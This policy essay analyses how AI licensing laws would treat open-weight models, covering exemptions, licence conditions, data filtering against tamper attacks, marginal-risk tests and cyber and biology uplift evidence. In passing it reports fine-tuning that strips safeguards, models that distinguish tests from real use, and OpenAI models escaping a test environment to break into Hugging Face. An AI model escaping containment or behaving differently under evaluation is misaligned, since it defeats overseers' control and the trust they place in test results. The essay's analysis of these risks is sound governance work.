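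That study covers every field and every kind of model, and vision models made up 62% of the use it found. The balance is different for language models. Dunivin (2026), *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles for the names of language models and trained classifiers to separate real use from passing mention. Another classifier removed disclosures that a chatbot had helped write the paper. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Among the 2026 papers that used a single family of models, which tend to be applied work, 44.0% used an open-weight family, about the same share as used OpenAI's GPT models. Among papers that used several families, which are more often research on AI itself, 87.2% included an open-weight one.

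AI researchers depend on open weights more than scientists who only need a tool do. *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of findings about models, includes findings from papers at the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. In those papers, almost none of the findings about closed models came from interventions, meaning experiments that change something and observe the result. Many more of the findings about open-weight models came from interventions.

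A licensing law would take away less of what researchers borrow than these figures suggest. Trišović and colleagues found that nearly three quarters of the models scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, and that in every field researchers typically used models at least three years old. They estimate that by 2024 scientists across all fields had adopted models above 100 billion parameters, including closed ones such as GPT-4, fewer than 10,000 times. No threshold discussed so far would cover a small vision model, and researchers would keep the weights they have already downloaded.

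The academic work exposed to licensing is research on the newest and largest open models. Dunivin's counts show that such research exists but not how much of it there is, because each model family includes models of very different sizes. In the first half of 2026, DeepSeek models appeared in 26.2% of the papers that used several families, and Moonshot's Kimi models in 4.8% (1,382 papers). Many of the DeepSeek papers may have used small models.

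On this evidence, the indirect effect is larger than the direct one. Companies reach a compute threshold years before universities do. More than 32,000 papers used an open-weight model family in half a year, while only a few academic teams train anything large. With a threshold of 10²⁶, both effects are close to zero for now, but at 10²⁵ a licence could already restrict the largest new open-weight models without affecting any academic model. This would mainly hurt people who study how the most capable models work and fail. They could continue with smaller models, but some behaviours appear only at larger scale.

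Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Chinese models accounted for 60.5% of the open-weight choices in Dunivin's single-family papers of 2026, though much of that figure reflects researchers at Chinese institutions. Among papers with no visible link to China, 9.2% used a Chinese open-weight model and 18.5% used one from elsewhere, after adjustment for other differences between papers. An American law that covered only domestic releases would therefore threaten the open-weight models that most researchers outside China prefer, and would probably push them towards Chinese ones.

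Some studies need more than a model's weights. Landay points out that without the training data, nobody can examine how that data shaped a model's cultural assumptions. Tse and colleagues accept that weights are not enough to reproduce a training run. For both kinds of work, researchers need open-source models such as Olmo and Apertus. If a licensing threshold ever covered these projects, it would affect few models, but the big companies offer no substitute for them.

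### Access through a company's service

A closed developer can offer researchers an account instead of the weights. Researchers then send text to the model through a programming interface (API) and receive its answers. Some services also let them fine-tune a copy that stays on the company's servers. This access is enough to measure accuracy or bias, compare products, or use the model as a research tool. Companies already give researchers credits for such use, as OpenAI does through its Researcher Access programme.

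A researcher with an account cannot look inside the model or keep a copy of it. If the company changes or retires the model, other scientists cannot repeat the experiment. Tan and colleagues add that companies can monitor outside evaluators and revoke their access, and that evaluators often cannot verify which version they are testing or whether the public gets the same one. OpenAI's terms also forbid using its models' outputs to develop competing models. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer in June 2026, any study in progress on those models had to stop, even if the researchers had an agreement with the company.

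*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) advises scientists to use an open-weight model wherever possible. It also says reviewers may reject a paper that draws inferences from a closed model without addressing these problems. Dunivin's figures suggest that many applied researchers don't follow the paper's advice.

Model choice also varies with funding. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) matched the funding acknowledgements of 104,226 papers with the models they used. Papers that acknowledged cloud credits from a company were less likely to involve open weights, while those that acknowledged donated hardware or time on public supercomputers were more likely to use open weights and build on existing models. Among Global South papers that engaged with a model, the share relying only on API access rose from 0.4% to 10.0%.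 These funding patterns are correlations, and researchers who already wanted a closed model may have been more likely to apply for credits. Still, the results suggest that replacing weights with credits would change the kind of research people do.

A more generous programme could come closer to replacing open weights. A company might let outside researchers run their own code on a model inside its data centre, read its internal activity, and return to the same version for several years. This would support a good deal of interpretability and safety work. But the company would still choose who gets in, and it could refuse a critic. Even if only one in a hundred of the 32,000 papers mentioned above needed a model over the threshold, companies would have to host more than 300 projects every six months, each with its own software. Such a programme could usefully supplement open weights, especially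 for models that nobody would publish anyway, but it seems unlikely to replace them.

### Academic exemptions as drafted

Legislators can also exempt universities explicitly. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes safety and reporting duties but does not require licenses, did so when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Under that version, accredited colleges and universities would not count as large developers to the extent that they were engaging in academic research. The governor later negotiated changes to the act, but a licensing bill could easily use the same wording.

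The words "to the extent" limit the exemption by activity as well as by institution. A university that trains a model for a study is exempt, but it might not be if it ran the model as a paid service. In a joint project, only the university is exempt. A corporate partner that supplied the engineers and computers would probably count as a developer, and the clause does not specify how to treat training that the two did together. Such joint projects are common in open research. The company Hugging Face, for example, led the collaboration that trained BLOOM, an early open alternative to GPT-3, on a French public supercomputer.

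A spin-out company has no accreditation, so the clause would not cover it even if professors founded it and graduate students staffed it. (Z.AI, whose framework appears above, began with technology transferred from Tsinghua University.) The clause would also exclude non-profit institutes, which is its oddest gap because the Allen Institute publishes some of the most thoroughly documented models that universities use.

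The clause does not mention publishing weights. Releasing a model alongside a paper is normal academic practice and would presumably qualify. But the Apertus team also wants developers to build products and services on its model, and the licence it chose permits commercial use. An official could reasonably ask whether that is still academic research. The 2025 text let a developer pass its status to somebody else, but only by transferring all intellectual property rights in the model. An open licence leaves those rights with the university, so publishing the model would not shift responsibility to the people who download it. The European Union's exemption covers models made solely for scientific research, and a model published for general use would have trouble qualifying.

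This matters little at present, because universities spend too little on computing for these laws to cover them. Under the 2025 text, a large developer had to have spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. The original Apertus run used about 6 million GPU-hours, which would have cost $100 million only at nearly $17 per GPU-hour. Khandelwal and colleagues give a price for a five-year cloud reservation that works out to about $1.85 an hour for an older GPU.

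An academic exemption also does not help university researchers obtain a company's weights if the company cannot get permission to publish them. To protect these researchers' work, a legislature would have to let the company give the weights to universities before, or instead of, the public. Weights shared in this way can leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did. A regulator might accept that risk for a model it considered only mildly dangerous, or it might require universities to guard the files as closely as the company does. Few laboratories of the size Khandelwal and colleagues describe could afford that level of security.

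## Licence conditions that published weights cannot meet

A developer must meet the licence conditions if its model is above the threshold and no exemption applies. Few of the usual conditions mention open models, and a closed developer can meet nearly all of them. A developer that publishes weights can meet some just as well, some only until publication, and some not at all once other people have copies.

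| Condition | Can an open-weight developer comply? | Wording it could meet |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | As well as a closed developer | Test the model in the forms others could give it |
| Published safety plan | As well as a closed developer | Describe the steps within the developer's power |
| Incident reporting | As well, for incidents it hears about | Report within a set time of learning of an incident |
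| Security of weights during training | Only before publication | Guard the weights until lawful publication |
| Identity checks | Only before publication | Check early testers and customers of the developer's own service |
| Monitoring of users | Only before publication | Monitor the same two groups |
| Shutdown | Impossible after publication | Shut down copies the developer controls |
| Withdrawal of a faulty model | Impossible after publication | Stop distributing it, warn users, offer a corrected version |
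| Lasting safeguards | Impossible to guarantee after publication | Withstand a stated amount of modification in a test |
| Responsibility for derivative models | Impossible if it means controlling them | Answer for changes the developer should have foreseen |

A legislature can reword any licence condition that open-weight developers cannot meet, but the new wording usually gives the regulator less control.

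### Conditions that apply before release

Developers can submit an open-weight model for testing as easily as a closed one. In July 2026 Anthropic called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and said the tests should determine whether open models pose a greater risk.

An unclear test result is a bigger problem for an open developer than for a closed one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If the results for a closed model are doubtful, a regulator can allow a limited release, watch what happens and revoke the licence if necessary. For an open model, the regulator has only one chance to decide, before the weights are published. The same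 testing rule could therefore stop more open models than closed ones.

An incident-reporting duty is compatible with open release if it covers only incidents the developer knows about, but not if it requires the developer to detect every serious incident. An open developer can report an attack that it reads about or that a researcher brings to its attention, but it cannot search its users' conversations for signs of one. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) observes that these developers often have no practical way to monitor, detect or remedy what others do with their models.

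Securing a model during training is no harder for an open developer than for a closed one, and it protects the public from the theft of an untested model. But the duty to secure weights needs an end date, because a statute that required licensees to keep weights secure for as long as anyone used the model would prohibit publishing them.

Identity checks and monitoring can also work until the weights are published. When the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then offered broader access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, according to Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI helped write. A licence could require this sequence without forbidding open release, which would give defenders some time to prepare.

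Once weights are published, Tse and colleagues would move the checks to the platforms that distribute models, such as Hugging Face. But if a platform had to approve every downloader, the model would no longer be open-weight in the ordinary sense. An approved user could also leak the weights, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. Duties to label AI-generated content are similarly hard to meet, because a company can add a watermark on its own servers but cannot make other people keep it when they run the model themselves.

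### Shutdown and withdrawal

Suppose a statute requires every licensee to be able to shut down its model promptly. A closed developer can comply by switching off its servers, but an open developer would have to reach copies on strangers' computers, possibly in other countries. It could comply only by not publishing the weights, so the rule would effectively ban open release even if no legislator intended that. Anderljung and colleagues at least acknowledged this effect in their white paper when they asked that developers be able to withdraw a model at short notice.

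The simplest fix is to limit the duty to copies the developer controls, as the final text of California's SB 1047 did. A withdrawal rule can similarly require the developer to take down its own files, warn users and offer a corrected model, though by then a flaw in a popular model may have spread to many products.

Limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls is less of a concession to open developers than it seems, because a closed developer can't shut down a stolen copy either. But good security makes theft less likely, whereas publishing the weights makes the loss of control certain. A regulator that accepts the narrower duty gives up the power to have a published model fully shut down in an emergency, so it has to rely much more on the decision it makes before release.

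Encrypted models may eventually offer another solution. Tse and colleagues describe early work on models that would run only after an authorised decryption step, though nobody has shown this at the scale of the largest models. Encryption would restore some control, but users would again need somebody's permission to run the model.

### Derivative models

A licence might make the original developer responsible for every model that others build from its weights. Alibaba would then have to answer for about 160,000 derivatives of Qwen. Even that count would be contentious, because what qualifies as a derivative is much less clear for models than for software, as Chae and colleagues point out. The term could cover fine-tuned copies, models trained on the original's outputs, and systems that combine several models.

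A regulator could instead ask developers to bind their users by contract. Chae and colleagues examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy, while 61.4% used permissive copyright licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. These licences grant such broad rights that a separate list of forbidden uses may have no legal force. A condition requiring binding limits on use would therefore rule out the most common way of publishing a model. Developers could still publish under custom licences that include such limits, as Meta and others already do, but they can hardly enforce those limits against people they cannot see.

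Responsibility could pass to whoever substantially changes a model. Tse and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice does roughly this, but they still regard responsibility for harmful modifications as unsettled. If the person who made the change is anonymous or beyond the reach of the courts, nobody answers for the harm. A compromise would hold the original developer responsible for changes it should have foreseen, provided the law specifies what the developer must test for. The developer could at least estimate that risk before publishing, unlike the unlimited risk of being responsible for everything anyone might build.

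### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Users can remove the safeguards from published weights, so a licence that required permanent safeguards would exclude every open-weight model that contains dangerous knowledge. Researchers have therefore tried to build models that never acquire such knowledge.

The best-known experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on all the data. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dual-use biology (biology that can help or harm). The strictest version discarded all of these, removing 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase and kept the harmless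 ones. This two-step filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The team then tested the models on biology questions that serve as a harmless proxy for weapons knowledge. In one question format, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no measurable loss on unrelated subjects. The team also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on relevant scientific papers. The filtered models were substantially resistant to this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, while safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps.

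Still, 300 million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of each model's earlier training data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not a very large amount, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect obtaining suitable text to be the bigger obstacle, because the research dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make. It is uncertain how much protection this obstacle gives, since nobody knows how good an attacker's data would have to be.

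Filtering also does not stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplies. A second safeguard, added after training, helped with this, but no defence the team tried held up when further training was combined with supplied text. Filtering seems to work better for removing precise knowledge than for changing general behaviour. In earlier studies, it did not reliably make models less willing to produce toxic text or comply with harmful requests.

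In later studies, filtering lasts longer than "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, but estimates of how much longer vary. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that, for a model of 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed only 1.5 times as much text to undo the filtering of whole documents as to undo unlearning, but 13 times as much to undo the filtering of individual tokens. The larger models in that study also took less effort to restore, relative to the compute used to train them, which suggests that filtering may be less durable in much bigger models.

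Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained a model to suppress the unwanted subject while it was learning everything else. At 1 billion parameters, restoring the lost knowledge took more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. They tested the method on medical knowledge, so the result shows it can work but not yet that it works for weapons. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends filtering to specialised biology models, whose developers typically publish the weights. Leaving out viral proteins made these models, especially the larger ones, worse at tasks involving viruses. Even so, the paper calls robust safeguards for open-weight models an unsolved problem.

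A filtered model is also less useful to vaccine researchers and others with good reasons to want the missing knowledge. To serve them, a company would ordinarily have to train a second model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, found a way to avoid this. They added a small module to the network for each sensitive subject and steered what the model learned about that subject into that module. Deleting a module removes much of the model's knowledge of its subject. A company could keep the complete model on its own servers for approved customers and publish a copy without the sensitive modules.

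In the main experiment, a model of 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. It performed about as well as five separately filtered models and took a fifth as much computation to train. In tests from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removal became more effective as the models grew. Deleting modules also worked better than filtering when the labelling was poor. When the researchers labelled only half the training data, the filtered model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. Deleting the modules instead lowered the figure to 60%, which still left the model with considerable knowledge of those subjects.

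The attack in these tests was mild. It used about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than the attack in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a harmful task, and did not study how the method interacts with the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The largest model was also tiny by commercial standards. Kimi K3 has more than 500 times as many parameters.

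Some dangerous abilities may not be separable from useful ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives cybersecurity as an example, because attackers and defenders need closely related skills. A licence condition requiring a model to lack dangerous knowledge might therefore work for some biological risks but fail for hacking. It might also fail if models can work out the missing facts from harmless material, and the paper lists whether they can as an open question.

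This research could support a rule that a model's safeguards must withstand a stated amount of further training, but it would not satisfy a rule that they must last forever. The regulator could raise the stated amount as methods improved. Such a rule would need an agreed test, but *TamperBench* (2026), which compares 21 open-weight models, reports that studies in the field use different attacks and measures.

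### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. No law required a licence, but the company ran the kind of test a licence might require. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it tested whether an adversary could train the larger model to reach what OpenAI calls High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

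In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained versions of an open-weight OpenAI model to stop refusing dangerous requests and to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. OpenAI did not release these versions. The team assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, good data and perhaps several million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not have built such a model from scratch.

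On OpenAI's own biology tests, the worsened model scored one point above the company's closed o3 model on one test and below it on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. In further tests by the outside group SecureBio, the worsened model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach High in either area, and the company published it.

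This test is fairly demanding because it measured what the weights could be modified to do, not just how the released model behaved. It could still have missed something, because Wallace and colleagues used small training sets and simple tools, and did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had left out of the original training. OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets roughly in half, with no clear effect on the model's performance. That suggests a developer cannot claim credit for filtering without showing that it worked, though this result is weak evidence about the much stricter filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

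OpenAI also evaluated its own model, whereas a licensing authority would presumably want evaluators who did not work for the applicant. The testing is also expensive. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own training system and specialists, which few universities or small companies could match. The Apertus team used a cheaper method, giving outside evaluators versions of its model without refusals, but these versions had no extra training in dangerous subjects. If a licence required the full test, including that training, smaller developers would probably need a public laboratory to carry it out for them.

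Later models may not pass even if an earlier one did. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could eventually reach High or worse even if each is only slightly more capable than the last. They add that even small open models might reach High if progress continues at a similar pace, and that safe releases will then probably depend on new methods, such as ways to prevent harmful modification.

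## Marginal risk as the test for approving an open release

OpenAI tested gpt-oss partly to find out whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. That was an estimate of marginal risk, the difference a release makes:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Suppose the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack next year is 5% if a developer keeps a model private and 7% if it publishes the weights. The marginal risk is then 2 percentage points. An official applying an absolute limit would ignore the 5% and consider only whether 7% is tolerable. Aviation uses absolute limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites an American standard under which the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A manufacturer has to meet that standard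 even if its rivals' aircraft are just as dangerous as its own.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk. Testers can give two models the same questions without estimating how many people want to carry out an attack. But somebody has to decide whether to compare the new model with web search without AI, closed models, open models already in circulation, or open models that another company is about to publish. The choice can determine whether the model looks dangerous or harmless.

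### The six-step framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure. The paper's 25 authors include academics, civil-society researchers and employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which have an interest in open models. For each kind of misuse, an assessor would take six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who might attempt the misuse, how, and with what resources.
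2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models. Criminals sent fraudulent emails long before they had language models, for example.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal penalties.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition, perhaps with the help of open models.
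6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stress that this doesn't make the six studies wrong, but the studies do not, on their own, show that open models increase the risk to society. In biosecurity, for instance, researchers had shown that open models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but the same information was on the internet.

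The paper also applies its framework to two cases, which show that the framework doesn't clear every open model. In early 2024, the paper judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had free tools, there was no known case of criminals successfully using an open model for this, and defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws first. It judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because anyone could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone, and victims had already suffered documented harm.

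The marginal risk test is also not a complete rule for approving releases, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It has no method for weighing benefits against risks, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. A licensing authority would have to add ways to do both and set a limit on acceptable extra risk.

### What NTIA recommended

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, applied marginal risk to national policy in 2024. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had called for a report on open weights, and NTIA received 332 public comments. Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security urged it to consider marginal risk.

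NTIA's *Background* chapter counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be greater with published weights than with closed ones. It must be greater than the risk from less capable models and from other technology, such as search engines. And it must come from future releases, beyond the risk from open models already available. The chapter adds that distributing an unsafe open model isn't wise just because equally unsafe systems exist. That warning is hard to reconcile with a test based only on marginal risk, because a model no more dangerous than an existing one would add almost no risk and would pass.

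NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* chapter therefore advised against restricting open weights "at this time". It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence, and keep the option of restricting certain classes of models later. NTIA acknowledged that most research is on models that are already public, so the evidence for restricting a model may arrive only after its release.

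President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). In August 2026 Zhang still found no clear mechanism for restricting open-weight models, an option NTIA had wanted to preserve. That month the White House told leading AI companies that its new voluntary testing programme would not cover open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reported that the exclusion applied "at least for now".

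### Small steps that add up

A limit on marginal risk restricts how much risk each release may add, but not the number of releases. Suppose the starting risk is 5%, as in the example above, and no release may add more than 3 percentage points. If five developers publish models one after another and each adds 2 points, every release is within the limit, but the total risk rises to 15%.

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
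|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 7% | 2 points | 2 points |
| B | 7% | 9% | 2 points | 4 points |
| C | 9% | 11% | 2 points | 6 points |
| D | 11% | 13% | 2 points | 8 points |
| E | 13% | 15% | 2 points | 10 points |

All five releases pass the marginal-risk test, but together they raise the risk from 5% to 15%. A single model that caused the same increase would have failed. The baseline rises with each release because officials compare each model with a world that already contains the previous ones. An absolute limit of 10% on total risk would have stopped release C.

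*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger in companies' safety policies. Some developers compare a new model with the technology of about 2023, others with the most dangerous models now available, and many don't specify which baseline they use. GovAI adds that total risk can rise even if a company only relaxes its safeguards to match a competitor's, because accidents such as bad health advice tend to increase with the number of users.

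The best reply to the drift objection is that defences improve too. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which warns of a "boiling frog" effect from many small increases, also says that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low as models improve. If better defences removed 1 point after each release in the table, the five releases would add 5 points instead of 10. But the regulator would have to measure that improvement, and it may not be responsible for the software patches or vaccine stocks that the improvement depends on.

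Returning to a fixed baseline creates a different problem, because once the risk has reached 15%, an official who compares every model with the original 5% would refuse even a model that adds nothing. A better rule might set a total allowance, say 6 points, and count against it only the risk that each release adds. Releases A, B and C would use up the allowance, D would fail, and a copy of A would still pass. But this rule favors whoever publishes first, and a late entrant could be refused only because earlier releases had used up the allowance.

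*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the moral argument that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for putting everyone's lives at risk, and that developers should coordinate to avoid building unacceptably dangerous models. This argument is stronger against companies that choose their own baselines than against a licensing authority, which can at least hold all domestic developers to one rule.

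### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A regulator can correct a mistaken approval of a closed model but not of an open one, so two models with the same estimated marginal risk may deserve different decisions. Suppose the best estimate for each is 2 points, but the risk could plausibly be as high as 6. If the limit is 3 points, a regulator might approve the closed model and monitor it, but refuse the open one because the top of its range exceeds the limit.

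But the open models already in the baseline can't be recalled either. If criminals can download an equally capable model today, refusing to approve a new one doesn't give the regulator back any control. Irreversibility therefore justifies much more caution about a model well ahead of other open models than about one that only matches them.

Later modification is harder to deal with. Tse and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1's better reasoning made misuse more practical if users could get around its safeguards, and that further training could make the model less safe. They also warn that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a good result before release may be misleading. A partial answer is to modify the new model and the older one in the same way and then compare them. This cancels out the effect of any technique that helps both equally, but a stronger model may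 gain more from future tools. Tse and colleagues suggest setting triggers in advance for repeating the comparison. If the model has already been published, the new results couldn't undo the release, but they could be used to warn defenders and inform the next release decision.

### How far open models trail closed ones

NTIA wanted the government to measure how long open models take to catch up with the leading closed ones. The research organisation Epoch AI put the average at four months for January to May 2026, using an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

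The four-month figure uses a generous definition of catching up, under which an open model had to beat the older leader in at least 5% of comparisons that allowed for uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that companies don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it notes that poor hosting of open models may exaggerate the difference on private tests.

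In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI gave each model 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also tested models on simulated company networks, including one with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it.

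These networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show that the models could break into a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. AISI found that a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model was less successful. A cheap model can add risk without being more capable, because an attacker can afford many more attempts.

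Later tests had similar results. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on real flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the gap in cyber capability at 6 to 7 months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

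Open models can add risk even when they trail closed models by several months. An attacker who uses a closed model has to get past its safeguards and may lose the account. An open model that only matches last winter's closed model can therefore give criminals help that they could not reliably get before. So an official should compare a new open model with the help people can actually get, not just with the highest-scoring model.

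### Laboratory evidence and the burden of proof

Test scores may also be a poor measure of what a person can do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together imitate the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

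The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). More AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of the other group), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

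So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it used models from mid-2025. These models were all closed, but with the classifiers off they are a reasonable stand-in for an open model of similar ability. By April 2026 one open model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored slightly higher on Epoch's general index than GPT-5, which participants received partway through the trial.

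Computer-based studies find much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling their odds of a correct answer. An authority that relied on written tests would therefore estimate a much larger increase in risk than one that relied on the laboratory trial.

With evidence this uncertain, the decision can depend on who bears the burden of proof. The range Hong and colleagues report includes both no effect and more than a doubling of a novice's chances, so an official could not use it to prove that AI increases the danger, and a developer could not use it to prove that AI less than doubles those chances. NTIA's finding of insufficient evidence likewise leads to approval if the government bears the burden and to refusal if the developer does.

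Özcan and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers. They want powerful models published only when credible evidence shows that the risks are manageable, and argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. AI Frontiers replies that such precaution falls disproportionately on open models. Licence applicants normally have to make the case for approval, so a legislature that wanted most open models approved would have to set a lower standard of proof or require officials to justify refusals.

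### Attackers and defenders

Kapoor and colleagues' fifth step raises the disputed question of whether open models help attackers or defenders more. In cybersecurity, both need to find the same flaws. Mistral's vice president of science told CNN that financial companies can use open models to build defences suited to their own systems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, answered that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

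Speed does seem to be defenders' weak point. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them, so attackers could still exploit the flaws in the interval.

AISI describes the delay between closed and open models as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies similar reasoning to AI systems that might escape human control, arguing that well-behaved closed models would have about six months to help people prepare for dangerous open ones. It describes deliberate misuse by people as more troubling. For both risks, the delay helps only if defenders get access to the closed models and act on what they find.

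Biology may favour attackers more strongly. Anthropic fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, whereas a vaccine programme would take years even in the best case. AI Frontiers would rely on defences outside the model, such as checks by companies that sell dangerous materials or synthetic biology services. These checks would protect against misuse of both open and closed models, but their value depends on how many suppliers carry them out. A regulator should therefore estimate the balance between attackers and defenders separately for each threat instead of assuming that openness generally helps defenders.

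### Foreign releases and lost benefits

A domestic regulator also has to consider what foreign developers will publish. Suppose an American open model would add 2 points of risk over a year. If a Chinese company has already published an equivalent, refusing the American model prevents almost nothing. If the equivalent will appear in six months, refusal prevents about half of that risk, or 1 point. If nobody else is close, it prevents the full 2 points. In 2026 the strongest open models in the government cyber tests were Chinese, so an American developer whose model only matched them would have a good case for approval.

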